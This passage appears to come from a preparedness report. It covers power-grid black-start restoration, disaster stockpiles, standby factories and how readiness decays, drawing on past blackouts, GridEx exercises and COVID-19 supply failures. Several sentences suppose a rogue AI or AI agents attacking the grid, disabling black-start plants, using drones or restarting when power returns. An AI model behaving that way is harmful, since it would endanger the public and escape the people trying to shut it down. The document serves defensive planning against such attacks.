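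60 × 0.05 × (added load ÷ generating capacity)

Suppose a single 100-megawatt generator is running. Adding a 5-megawatt block lowers the frequency by 0.15 hertz, to 59.85, which is harmless. Adding 20 megawatts lowers it to 59.4, low enough for automatic equipment on many American grids to start cutting customers off again. The frequency initially dips below these levels because the governor takes a few seconds to respond. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, tells its operators to keep each block within 5% of running capacity.

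After a long outage, it is hard to predict how much power each block of customers will draw. Refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners all switch on together, so a neighbourhood may briefly draw twice its usual power. A big data center can use 100 megawatts or more, so operators would want to reconnect it late and in stages. If officials had cut the power to stop a rogue AI, they would have to disconnect its machines before power returned, or restoring the grid would restart the AI.

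Before joining two islands, operators match their frequency and voltage and wait until their alternating currents are in step. If they close the switch at the wrong moment, the surge can damage generators or black out both islands. Once joined, the islands are steadier because more generators share each disturbance.

### Contracts, payment and tests

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power industry in the United States and much of Canada. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved NERC's current restoration standards, EOP-005-3 and EOP-006-3, in *Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards* (2018). EOP-005-3 applies mainly to the companies that run transmission lines and black-start plants, while EOP-006-3 applies to reliability coordinators, the organizations that oversee the grid across a wide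 region.

NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (EOP-005-3) requires each transmission operator to have a restoration plan approved by its reliability coordinator. The plan must name the black-start units and cranking paths and explain how nuclear plants will get the outside power they need for safety. The operator must also have a written agreement or agreed procedures with each black-start plant. The table lists the main recurring duties under the two standards.

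| Duty | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|
| Start each black-start unit without help from the grid | Every three calendar years |
| Check by simulation, testing or analysis of real events that the whole plan works | Every five years |
| Review the plan | Every year |
| Train control-room operators in restoration | Every year |
| Train plant staff, and field crews with unusual restoration tasks | Two hours every two calendar years |
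| Hold regional restoration drills | Twice a year |

Plant owners must also report within 24 hours any known change that affects a unit's role in the plan. This is a good rule, but it doesn't cover faults that nobody has noticed.

The tests cover individual units much better than the whole plan. A unit has to start without outside power and energize a bus. If energizing a bus isn't possible during the test, the tester can instead confirm that the unit is capable of it. An operator can check the cranking path, the larger plants and the blocks of customers entirely by simulation, because a full test would mean blacking out real customers. As a result, a plan can meet the standard for decades without anyone having carried it out from start to finish.

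Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, invites bids from plant owners and pays the winners an hourly fee for standing by, while PJM, another grid operator, sets payments with a formula based on the owner's costs. Either way, customers pay every year for a service they may never need. This is a fairly clear example of pre-positioned capacity, because a standing payment can keep private equipment available for a public emergency. A government could pay data centers to maintain tested cut-offs in the same way.

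### The blackouts of 2003 and 2025

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 local time on 28 April 2025. It was Europe's worst blackout in more than 20 years, according to the investigators' factual report, quoted in WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*.

Within about half an hour, Spain was receiving power over lines from France and Morocco, and hydroelectric plants inside the country began black starts. By 15:30 Spain had eight working islands, according to Power Peak Digest's account of the factual report. Some first attempts failed, and some lines tripped repeatedly. Portugal's two black-start plants also failed at first, and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. Operators had fully restored Portugal's transmission system by 00:22, almost 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's by 04:00, almost 15½ hours after it.

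Restoring power took longer after the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario, which began shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August and affected about 50 million people. New York City had its power back after about 29 hours, but some parts of the United States waited four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week, according to the joint US-Canadian task force that investigated.

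Recovery in Ontario was slow partly because a nuclear reactor that shuts down suddenly can take days to return to service. Four of Ontario's reactors instead reduced their output and kept running without the grid, ready to reconnect within hours. EOP-005-3 allows a unit designed to stay energized without the grid to count as a black-start unit.

Both regions had some working power to restart from. Spain had help from two neighbours. In 2003, an island of the grid around the large hydroelectric plants on the Niagara and St Lawrence rivers kept running, and operators used it to help restore New York and Ontario. An attacker who also blacked out the neighbouring grids would remove that help, so these restoration times are probably optimistic for a large attack.

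Investigators took nearly 11 months to publish their final explanation of the Iberian blackout. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes it to a combination of many factors, including oscillations, weak voltage control, and generators that disconnected in Spain. The operators could safely restore power the same night without understanding these causes. After an attack, restarting before anyone knows how the intruder got in could let the intruder attack again.

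According to Digital Substation, the final report also called for mandatory black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to the equipment that controls voltage or protects the grid. Requiring tests after such changes would be a useful addition to the American rule, because a new control system can break a procedure that previously worked.

### Texas in February 2021

Texas came close to a total blackout during a severe cold spell in February 2021. For more than two days, ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, averaged 34,000 megawatts of generation out of service, nearly half of its highest winter demand that year, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). To prevent a collapse, operators there and in neighbouring regions cut off 23,418 megawatts of demand, the largest deliberate disconnection in US history.

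Early on 15 February, ERCOT's frequency spent more than four minutes below 59.4 hertz. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, many more generators would have disconnected automatically to prevent damage, and ERCOT might have needed a black start. It would have had little outside help, because Texas has only small connections to the rest of the American grid.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that nine of ERCOT's 13 primary black-start generators, the units meant to restart the grid, had trouble at some point during the crisis, as did six of the 15 backups. Some ran out of fuel, and the weather damaged others. These failures happened at various times, so the count doesn't show how many units would have started at the worst moment. But a restoration plan depends on specific units in specific places, and losing only a few could have closed several cranking paths.

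The federal inquiry recommended further study of whether black-start units in Texas would be available in cold weather, according to Mondaq's *FERC and NERC Issue Critical Report on February 2021 Freeze*. The resulting study, Texas RE's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability Study in the Texas Interconnection*, covered testing, fuel switching, fuel contracts, and the pipes and other equipment that deliver fuel. Companies took part voluntarily.

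Fuel is a serious weakness because some of the equipment that produces and moves natural gas runs on electricity. A gas-fired unit that can start without the grid may still be unable to run if the blackout cuts off its gas. Storing oil on site would help if the unit can switch to it in freezing weather. A test on a mild day with gas flowing normally would not reveal these problems.

In the Texas case, the cold that caused the emergency also disabled the equipment for ending it, and any standby capacity could fail in the same way. An AI attacker could cause such a failure deliberately by disabling the black-start plants before attacking the rest of the grid.

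### GridEx

Every two years since 2011, power companies in North America have practised responding to an attack on the grid in an exercise called GridEx. NERC's Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) runs it. For two days, staff at their own workplaces receive timed messages about simulated attacks and failures, and respond using their real emergency plans. Each company can adapt the scenario to its own equipment. Executives and senior officials then spend a day discussing the policy problems.

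The GridEx VII exercise, in November 2023, had about 15,000 participants from some 250 organizations. Its scenario began with degraded communications, followed by physical and cyber attacks on substations in Louisiana and Texas. According to ASIS International, one regional grid operator then faced a ransom demand, found that its backup systems seemed corrupted, and could not reach a critical member of its computer staff. The exercise ended with the recovery a month later, when repairs were still under way.

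More than 370 organizations took part in GridEx VIII on 18–20 November 2025, an increase of 48% according to the American Public Power Association (2025). SkySafe's *Modernize Energy Grid Security with These 5 Takeaways from GridEx VIII* (2026) reports over 28,000 participants. The scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state. Utility Dive reports that drones targeted a switchyard at a nuclear plant and a transformer station, and SkySafe adds that the exercise included cyberattacks and telecommunications failures. SkySafe sells drone-detection systems and so has a commercial reason to emphasize drones, but NERC raised the subject too.

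NERC published its lessons in March 2026. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* lists three main recommendations:

- Military bases should work with power companies to establish how much reliable electricity they need and what threatens it.
- Reliability coordinators and the industry's council of executives should improve how they communicate in a large emergency.
- The American and Canadian governments should help companies find technology they can legally use against drones, and clarify what support the government would give.

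The drone recommendation concerns the authorization step of the response time R. US airspace rules treat a drone like any other aircraft, so utilities can detect one over a substation but generally can't touch it until it lands. AI agents controlling drones would benefit from the same delay. A defence law signed in December 2025 gave state and local police more power to act against drones, which may help if officers can arrive in time.

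Published accounts of GridEx VIII do not mention an AI attacker. The scenario is still useful preparation for one, because a utility's staff would see many of the same failures whether people or AI agents had caused them. It is less useful for rehearsing an attack that changes tactics within minutes at hundreds of sites. The organizers could add such an attack to GridEx IX in 2027 by letting an AI system choose the next attack in response to what the players do.

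The exercise has led to some changes. Earlier reports recommended involving more small utilities and Canadian companies, and E-ISAC responded with shorter, ready-made scenarios. Participation by small and medium-sized utilities then rose by 70%, according to SecurityWeek. NRECA's *Co-op Participation More Than Doubles in Latest GridEx Cybersecurity Drill* reports that the number of electric cooperatives taking part rose from 35 to 77. After GridEx VII, the industry worked on a backup for the reliability coordinators' hotline and a directory of satellite phone numbers, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII’s security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*.

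Communications problems have been harder to fix. They were a major concern in the 2021 and 2023 GridEx exercises, and were again the subject of a recommendation in 2025. NERC's recommendations from GridEx are not binding, and reliable backup links are expensive, so the same weakness can show up in several exercises before anyone pays to fix it.

GridEx also cannot show whether the equipment works. Participants can decide to start a black-start unit without finding out whether its batteries are flat. They know the date in advance, so the right people are probably at work, and the exercise lasts only two days. Companies that adapt the scenario may leave out what they would find hardest. GridEx is therefore much better at revealing missing phone numbers and unclear responsibilities than at measuring R.

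### Restarting a grid under attack

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research agency, tested restoration with real equipment. Its RADICS programme, which began in 2016, developed tools for restarting a grid during a cyberattack. It aimed to restore power within seven days, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*. That is about 11 times as long as Spain took in 2025, which suggests that DARPA expected an attack to make restoration much harder.

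In November 2018, DARPA held a seven-day trial on Plum Island, off Long Island, New York. In the scenario, a cyberattack had left the country without power for weeks. Grid operators had to restore power to an important site, substation by substation, from the one utility still running, while cybersecurity researchers tried to keep that utility free of malware (Defense One, 2018). The trial used live 13.2-kilovolt lines and tested seven research projects (E&E News, *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*).

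The organizers deliberately undid the teams' progress. At one point a simulated attack opened the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations at once, and the operators had to start again, according to Newman (2018). Unlike a storm, which might damage a newly repaired line by chance, an attacker can wait for crews to finish a repair and then undo it.

A hypothetical example shows how much such setbacks can delay a restart. Suppose a crew must restore seven substations in order, and each attempt takes an hour and has the same chance of escaping a successful attack. In one version, a successful attack blacks out everything restored so far. In the other, the crew keeps each restored part running as a separate island, so it loses only the current attempt.

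| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average time if an attack undoes everything | Average time if it undoes one step |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| 90% | 11 hours | 8 hours |
| 70% | 37 hours | 10 hours |

Restarting the grid as separate islands saves more than a day against a strong attacker but makes little difference against a weak one. Small islands have few generators to steady their frequency, and operators would have to delay joining them until they were fairly sure the attacker had gone. Each island also needs its own black-start plant, so a region with only two or three cannot create many islands. This is an argument for paying for more black-start plants than a storm would require.

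The operators' instruments may also be wrong. DARPA (2021) gives the example of a substation that falsely appears to have power, so nobody tries to restore it. Bad information is dangerous even without an attacker. Before the 2003 blackout, alarm software at an Ohio utility failed, and the operators did not realize for more than an hour that they were missing warnings.

One remedy is a second set of sensors that does not depend on the utility's main control system. The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association tested such a system at Plum Island, according to T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery*. Other RADICS tools helped responders understand an attack and isolate the affected networks. The trial results are encouraging but limited, because a real regional grid has hundreds of substations and many kinds of old equipment.

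Utility staff can also restore power without the control computers. In December 2015, hackers used the control systems of Ukrainian power companies to cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within about six hours. The wider grid was still running, so this was not a black start. But manual switches are hard for an AI to interfere with from a distance, so they are a valuable backup if utilities keep them and have enough people who can use them. Manual work cannot quickly replace destroyed equipment, such as a large transformer.

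Crews have to coordinate, since connecting a block of customers at the wrong moment can bring down an island. Participants in GridEx VI, held in 2021, agreed that losing communications would essentially halt restoration, according to Utility Dive. The backup batteries for phone networks and the batteries that operate a substation's switches and sensors may last only hours. Operators who wait for investigators to declare the control systems clean may find that remote switching no longer works.

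Satellite phones, radios and printed copies of the restoration plan are cheap precautions. NERC requires each operator to keep a copy of the plan in its main and backup control rooms, but the copy can be electronic. An intruder who controls the computers could delete or alter an electronic copy just when the operators need it.

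## Stockpiles and standby factories

A utility can replace a destroyed transformer quickly only if somebody has already built a suitable one. Masks, ventilators and vaccines pose the same problem in an outbreak. A government can stockpile the goods itself, pay a supplier for first claim on them, or pay to keep a factory ready to make them. Each option mainly shortens the mobilization step of the response time R. The United States tried all three before or during the COVID-19 pandemic, with mostly poor results.

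### What each arrangement buys

| Arrangement | What the government pays for | Time it saves | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods held ready | Purchase, storage, and replacement when goods expire | Months of manufacturing. Delivery takes hours or days | There are too few goods, or they suit a different emergency |
| Contract for priority supply | An agreed price and a place ahead of other customers | Negotiation, and part of the wait | The supplier is late, or has promised the same output to several buyers |
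| Factory kept warm | Idle equipment, trained staff and inspections | Building and staffing a plant, which can take years | Staff lack practice, and the products fail quality checks |

The main American example of goods held ready is the Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of medicines and medical supplies that dates from 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023), officials plan to deliver its prepacked containers, which hold less than 5% of the stock, anywhere in the country within 12 hours of a decision to send them. That is too slow for victims of nerve agents, so antidotes are stored at more than 1,340 local sites.

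Some suppliers store goods on the government's behalf and sell the older items to their ordinary customers before they expire. Delivery from these suppliers takes 24 to 36 hours, and the government doesn't pay to replace expired stock. But this works only if ordinary customers buy enough, and the stockpile needs more of some antibiotics than those customers would buy.

A stock has to last until production catches up with demand. Greenawald, Moore and Yorio (2020), in *Inhalation and Exhalation Resistance and Filtration Performance of Stockpiled Air-Purifying Respirators*, note that this can take upwards of three months for protective equipment. Suppose hospitals need 10 million masks a day, factories make 2 million, and output rises steadily to meet demand over 90 days. The daily shortfall starts at 8 million and shrinks to zero, so the country needs a stock of

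½ × 8 million × 90 = 360 million masks.

If standby factories cut the 90 days to 45, a stock of 180 million would be enough. A government can therefore trade stockpiles against standby factories, provided the factories start on time.

### Masks that nobody replaced

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the stockpile distributed 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95% of airborne particles, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. In December 2019 it held 12.6 million, according to *Public Health Preparedness*, a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

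In March 2020, officials at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) estimated that the country would need about 3.5 billion N95s, according to Newser's *12 Secretive Warehouses Comprise a Vital US Stockpile*, which summarizes an NBC News report. The stockpile had less than 0.4% of that. Restocking another 85 million after 2009 would have raised the share to only about 3%, so the failure to do so explains a small part of the shortage. The stockpile's managers had never planned to supply the whole country through a long emergency.

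They had also decided, on a tight budget, to favour goods that they could not buy quickly on the open market. Excluding COVID-19 funds, anthrax and smallpox products took about three-quarters of the money HHS committed to medical supplies for the stockpile in fiscal years 2015 to 2021, while protective equipment took 0.1%. The rule makes sense when one city runs short of masks, because a supplier elsewhere can fill the gap, but in a pandemic hospitals around the world place orders in the same few weeks. American hospitals also kept very little in reserve because they relied on frequent deliveries.

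Officials had some warning of this. Crimson Contagion, a federal exercise in August 2019 that simulated an influenza pandemic, found that manufacturers could not meet demand and that countries would keep supplies for their own citizens. The organizers issued their report in January 2020, too late to act on it. The interagency group that was supposed to review the stockpile every year did not meet from 2018 to 2020, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023). As a result, managers were still buying from a list of priorities drawn up in 2016 and 2017.

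Distribution went well by comparison. Staff adapted an influenza plan and sent out 90% of the relevant supplies between 11 and 24 March 2020. According to Fortune (2020), HHS placed its first bulk order for N95s on 12 March, 51 days after the first reported American case, and expected no big deliveries until the end of April. The stockpile therefore had almost no masks for about five weeks. Ordering in late January would probably have helped more than a faster delivery system, although buyers in China were already competing for supplies by February.

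Many of the masks were past their expiry dates, but most still worked. Greenawald and colleagues, at the federal institute for workplace safety, tested 3,971 respirators from ten stockpiles. Ten of the twelve models had a shelf life set by the manufacturer, and every sample of those models had exceeded it. Even so, 98% of all the respirators met the standards for filtering and breathing resistance. The researchers found mould at one local stockpile, which had kept its masks in an outdoor trailer for at least seven years. AIHA (2020), an association of workplace health specialists, reported that the institute had warned users of expired masks against a "false sense of confidence". Still, the main problem in 2020 was the shortage of masks rather than their age.

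The government then committed $6.1 billion of COVID-19 money to supplies for the stockpile in fiscal years 2020 and 2021, ten times the stockpile's regular budget for 2019. By February 2022 the stockpile held 626 million N95s, about twice its new goal of a 90-day supply.

### Ventilators ordered six years too slowly

In September 2014 HHS contracted with Philips to develop a cheap ventilator for the stockpile. The government paid about $14 million for development and got an option to buy 10,000 machines at $3,280 each. Under the original schedule, Philips would have delivered the last of them in June 2019. The House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy's *The Trump Administration's Failures in Contract Management and Inept Negotiation* (2020) describes how deliveries departed from that schedule.

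The Obama administration granted one extension for development and the Trump administration granted three. HHS did not exercise its option until September 2019, which made the first 2,500 ventilators due in June 2020. On 21 January 2020 Philips offered to speed up delivery, and HHS took six weeks to reply. It then agreed to a change that Philips said would help but that removed every deadline before September 2022. In April the government ordered 43,000 of another Philips model at $15,000 each. The subcommittee considered the two models functionally identical.

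Democratic staff wrote the report, which criticizes the Trump administration more harshly than the earlier delay. According to ProPublica, Philips rejected the report's conclusions and attributed the higher price to faster delivery. The government later cancelled part of the second order. But the dates are enough to explain the failure. For almost six years HHS was paying for a design and a right to buy, and it received no ventilators under the old contract until Philips delivered the first 200 in June 2020.

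A priority contract is safer if the buyer takes a small first batch early, because if that batch is late, the buyer still has time to find another supplier. The contract should also state how fast the supplier must increase production in an emergency, and what the supplier owes if it doesn't. The Defense Production Act lets the government move ahead of other customers, but the government would still have had to wait for Philips to start making the machines.

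Of the ventilators already in the stockpile, 2,109 were unavailable after a maintenance contract lapsed in the summer of 2019, according to The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020). HHS replied that 16,600 machines worked and that the others were in routine maintenance, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. On either account, about one in nine of the stockpiled ventilators was out of use when hospitals most wanted them.

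### The Baltimore vaccine plant

Emergent BioSolutions owned a plant in Baltimore that HHS had supported since 2012 as one of three centers for making vaccines in an emergency. In May 2020 the government awarded the company a $628 million contract to support vaccine production. Emergent had to keep the reserved capacity, including the building, equipment and staff, "in a state of readiness". Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca then hired the plant to make their COVID-19 vaccines.

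The plant was not ready. In April 2020, a month before the award, federal inspectors had found inadequate training and weak protection against contamination, according to *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022). Emergent hired temporary workers, most of whom had little or no experience working with drugs. That autumn, microbes contaminated several batches of the AstraZeneca vaccine. In February 2021, employees removed labels marking a possible quality problem about an hour before inspectors toured the plant. The next month, tests showed that a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine contained material from AstraZeneca's. A Johnson & Johnson representative blamed poor decontamination and waste disposal.

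The government halted production in April 2021 and let the Johnson & Johnson work resume that summer, but the quality problems continued. In August 2022 the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) announced that another 135 million doses had been rejected, bringing the total lost to 525 million.

| What happened to the doses | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Regulators released them | 180 million |
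| Destroyed because of quality failures before the halt | 240 million |
| Expired while in quarantine | 60 million |
| Rejected after production resumed | 225 million |
| **Total** | **705 million** |

Only about a quarter of the doses were fit for use. The government had paid Emergent $330 million by the time HHS ended the contract in November 2021. These figures also come from Democratic staff, but they are based on company records. A Food and Drug Administration official also admitted that his agency had assumed too much about Emergent's experience.

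Equipment can still run after years of standing idle, but new staff cannot learn to make vaccines safely at scale in a few weeks. The European Union has tried to avoid this problem by reserving capacity at plants that already make vaccines. Under its EU FAB contracts, signed in 2023, it pays up to €160 million a year for the right to 325 million doses of annual production in an emergency, or about €0.49 per dose of capacity. The plants can serve other customers between emergencies, so their staff stay in practice. Nobody has yet used this capacity in a pandemic, and switching a busy line to a new product will take time.

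### Smallpox vaccine

The stockpile's smallpox vaccine is a better example. The United States has enough for a nationwide campaign, although the last natural case was in 1977. Officials knew exactly which virus they were preparing for, and a working vaccine already existed. They also kept most of their targets stable for years, which gave manufacturers a reason to stay in the business.

Regular purchases for the stockpile also kept factories working and gave their staff practice in making the real product. In fiscal years 2015 to 2021, HHS spent $1.7 billion on four anthrax and smallpox products that a 2016 review had singled out, partly to keep their production lines active. All four came from a single company, which sold them mainly to the US government.

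Smallpox has not returned, so the government has never needed the vaccine for its original purpose. But in 2022 officials used stockpiled smallpox vaccine against mpox, a disease caused by a related virus, with qualified success. The newer, safer vaccine ran short in the first months, partly because much of the American supply was still in bulk form at the manufacturer in Denmark, not in vials.

Cost also prevents a government from buying this level of protection against every pathogen that somebody might design with AI. In December 2019, HHS expected anthrax and smallpox products alone to cost $1.04 billion in fiscal year 2022, but Congress gave the whole stockpile $845 million that year.

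### The 100 Days Mission

Factories can't make a vaccine until someone has designed and tested it. The 100 Days Mission, which Britain promoted as chair of the G7 in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. Regulators first authorized a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

Designing an mRNA vaccine takes little of the total development time. The American company Moderna gave the first trial dose of its COVID-19 vaccine 63 days after settling on the design. Most of the time that could be saved is in trials, regulatory review and the start of mass production. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine research, therefore supports prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, along with trial sites and manufacturers that can start quickly. If a new virus belongs to a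 family that researchers have already studied, they can change the vaccine's target and reuse much of the earlier safety work.

The fourth annual report from the secretariat that tracks the mission, published in January 2025, found that tests and treatments lagged behind vaccines. In August 2025, HHS began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. This was a setback because mRNA is one of the fastest technologies for responding to an unfamiliar virus.

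The designer of an engineered pathogen could undermine the plan by choosing a virus that no prototype vaccine covers or by altering the part that a vaccine targets. Even if everyone met the target, mass vaccination could begin on day 100, and most people would wait months longer for a dose. Until then, the response would depend heavily on masks and other protective equipment, and a 90-day supply would run out ten days before the first vaccine arrived.

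### Large power transformers

A large power transformer raises voltage for long-distance transmission or lowers it for local use. It can weigh 100 to 400 tons, and moving one may require a special railway wagon. Few factories can build the largest units. Utilities usually order each transformer with the voltages, capacity and electrical characteristics needed at a particular site, so a spare from one substation often won't suit another.

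In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated average waits of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for one that connects a generator to the grid. A utility that lost one to an attack and had no spare might have to manage without it for two and a half years. A compatible spare could cut this to weeks. Operators can often route power around a single loss, so the danger is losing many transformers in one region.

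American utilities share spare transformers in several ways. Members of the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, which an industry association started in 2006, must keep spares and sell them to members that need them if a terrorist attack leads the president to declare an emergency. The company Grid Assurance stores transformers in its own warehouses for utilities that pay a subscription. Both arrangements cost much less than a full set of spares for every utility, but they depend on few utilities needing help at once.

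The terrorism condition could delay help in an AI emergency, because the attacker may be as hard to identify as in RAND's exercise. If the attackers were AI agents acting on no one's behalf, utilities might have to argue about whether the attack was terrorism before anyone had to sell a transformer. The members could avoid this by making the duty to sell depend on the damage instead of the motive.

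More adaptable equipment would also help. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved three modular transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in less than a week. Congress later asked for a plan for a national reserve, but in 2017 the Department of Energy recommended relying mainly on the industry's own programs. Given today's waiting times, a government that wanted a public reserve would have to order it years ahead and compete with utilities that need transformers now.

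### Stocks for AI threats

Protective equipment is the best-established stock for an AI-assisted biological attack, because a good mask filters out airborne pathogens, even new ones. The United States has about 18 million health-care workers, so the stockpile's goal of 300 million N95s comes to about 17 masks each, less than three weeks' supply at one a day. Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, promotes reusable respirators with replaceable filters. One can last a worker for months, so 18 million could replace billions of disposable masks, though they are bulkier and need cleaning.

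The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal to rotate the N95 stock through ordinary use and keep factories producing at a steady base level. HHS officials told GAO that protective equipment is cheap and lasts a long time, so rotating it generally costs more than storing it. The finding that 98% of old respirators still worked supports their view. The case for steady production is stronger, because factories that are already running can meet demand sooner.

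The equivalent stocks for a cyberattack are clean copies of data and clean machines to run them on. American banks already have a shared scheme, Sheltered Harbor, whose members store protected copies of customers' account records apart from their normal networks. Most other organizations make their own arrangements.

After the NotPetya malware spread through its network in 2017, the shipping company Maersk had to rebuild its computer systems, installing about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. It could restore a crucial part of its login system only because a power cut had disconnected one machine in Ghana before the malware reached it. With a planned offline copy, Maersk would not have had to rely on luck. If thousands of companies had to rebuild at the same time, they would compete for the same computers, just as hospitals competed for masks. Backups can also contain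 the intruder, so an organization needs several from different dates.

CISA's SHARES programme already links high-frequency radio stations that work without the internet, run by government agencies, companies and volunteers across the United States. Their signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and can cross the country without cables, satellites or phone masts. They carry little data, but enough for orders and status reports. Because AI can now imitate a familiar voice, operators would need code words or another check, agreed in advance and kept off any network.

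Computing power reserved for defenders is mostly a proposal. In a large attack, many victims could need to run their own AI models at once, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. In 2020 companies, universities and US government laboratories pooled supercomputers for COVID-19 research. In 2021 a White House working group used that experience to draw up a blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve, which would mobilize computers and experts in many kinds of emergency.

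Chips are poorly suited to stockpiling because they become outdated within a few years. It would be better to let researchers or companies use the machines in normal times and require them to hand them over within, say, an hour in an emergency. This is similar to having suppliers sell off older medicines, and it keeps the staff in practice. But ordinary users could give an intruder a way in, so part of the reserve should stay disconnected and hold models that defenders have already vetted.

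## How readiness decays between emergencies

Readiness decays unnoticed because emergency equipment, plans and powers may go unused for years. A flat battery in a standby generator, for example, can go undetected until someone runs a test or the power fails.

Physical ageing is only part of readiness decay. The engineer who understood a control system retires, or a supplier updates the software that a procedure depends on. After several quiet years, standby capacity looks like an easy budget cut. Legal authority can lapse, as most of the Defense Production Act did for six weeks in 2025, or stay in force while the technology changes until the law's definitions no longer fit it. Owners have to test what still works, because age alone is a poor guide. Most of the expired masks in American stockpiles still filtered properly.

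### The chance of failure on demand

Safety engineers measure readiness by the average probability of failure on demand. This is the chance that a standby item does not work when somebody needs it at a random moment. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive it for equipment that staff test at regular intervals. Suppose hidden failures arise at a constant rate λ, and a test every T years finds and repairs all of them. At time t after a test, the chance that the item still works is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval and subtracting the result from 1 gives

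P = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

When λT is small, P is about λT/2, because a failure that occurs between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average.

The table uses λ = 0.2 a year, or one failure every five years on average. The last column is for a response that needs five such items, for example a monitoring system, a draft order, a contact list, a stop command and a backup model.

| Time between tests | Chance that one item fails | Chance that all five work |
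|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.8% | 96% |
| One year | 9% | 61% |
| Three years | 25% | 24% |
| Five years | 37% | 10% |

With yearly tests, each item looks fairly reliable, but the whole response fails about two times in five.

The last column assumes that the items fail independently, so its figures may be too high or too low. If staff test all five items on the same day, all five are most likely to work just after the test and least likely to work just before the next one. The average chance that all five work then rises to 63% with yearly tests and 20% with five-yearly ones. But just before a five-yearly test the chance is below 1%, and an attacker who knew the schedule could strike then.

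Assuming that backups fail independently is dangerously optimistic. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a safety system with three identical components, two of which must work. If 10% of component failures have a cause that disables all three, these shared causes account for about 87% of the system's chance of failure, so adding a fourth identical component would hardly help.

The formula also assumes that failures are unrelated to the emergency and that tests find every failure. In Texas in 2021, though, the cold that threatened the grid also disabled black-start units. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, discuss failures that routine tests miss. For example, a fire detector in the wrong place can pass every test and still miss a fire. If yearly tests miss a tenth of the failures in the example above, the missed ones accumulate at 0.02 a year, and after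 ten years of passed tests there would be an 18% chance that the item was broken.

### The reserve cargo ships

The US government keeps a reserve of cargo ships to carry military equipment overseas in a war. Most wait in port with reduced crews and must be ready to sail within days. In the 1990–91 Gulf War, two ships that should have been ready in five days took 60 and 131 days, according to gCaptain, a shipping news site. US Transportation Command and the Maritime Administration responded by starting surprise tests called Turbo Activations.

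The September 2019 test was exceptionally large. The fleet had 61 ships, averaging 44 years old. In March, officials had told Congress that mechanical problems made 13 of them unusable. By the time the orders went out, 22 were unavailable, according to gCaptain's *Turbo Activation 19-Plus*. In an early count by gCaptain, 23 of 28 ships (82%) activated on time, slightly below the 85% goal in a RAND report.

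The 82% also overstates the fleet's readiness because it excludes ships that were already unavailable. At that rate, about 32 of the 39 available ships would have been ready on time, just over half of the 61.

Even that may overstate how ready the ships would be in a real war. RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* found that the tests did not accurately reflect what a ship and its crew would have to do on a mission, and that some ships had been tested several times and others rarely or never. gCaptain's *Turbo Activation Ready Set Sealift* notes that a later exercise never activated every ship of the same class, so each ship that sailed had an idle sister ship that could lend it parts or crew. In a full mobilization, the sister ship would need those parts and crew itself.

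RAND also found that the ships had to maintain equipment that nobody used any more, because the official requirements were out of date. The required arrival times were earlier than the rest of the delivery system could support, so meeting them would not have shortened the response time R.

### The national emergency alert

The Emergency Alert System lets the president address the country through radio and television stations. Stations had used it for local warnings since the 1990s, but nobody tested it nationwide until 9 November 2011. In that test, 83% of broadcasters and 73% of cable operators succeeded (Lung, *FCC Releases Report on 2011 Nationwide EAS Test*). Many stations reported sound problems, and many cable operators did not file the required reports.

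Later results were much better. In 2021, 89.3% of participants received the test message and 87.1% passed it on. In 2023 the figures were 96.6% and 93.6%, according to Michigan Media's *FCC Releases October 2023 National EAS Test Report* (2024). But the Federal Communications Commission thinks the rates probably rose because the government also sent the 2023 message over the internet, whereas stations could receive the 2021 message only over the air. The 2021 figures are therefore a better guide to how the system would perform if an AI attack disabled the internet.

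TV Technology's *Nationwide EAS Test Numbers Improve* reports that the 2023 test, the seventh, still exposed "operational readiness failures" at some stations and much worse results in several US territories. Repeated testing seems to have helped, but the remaining failures are concentrated in particular places, so the national average of 96.6% overstates how reliably the message reaches those territories.

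### Emergency generators at nuclear plants

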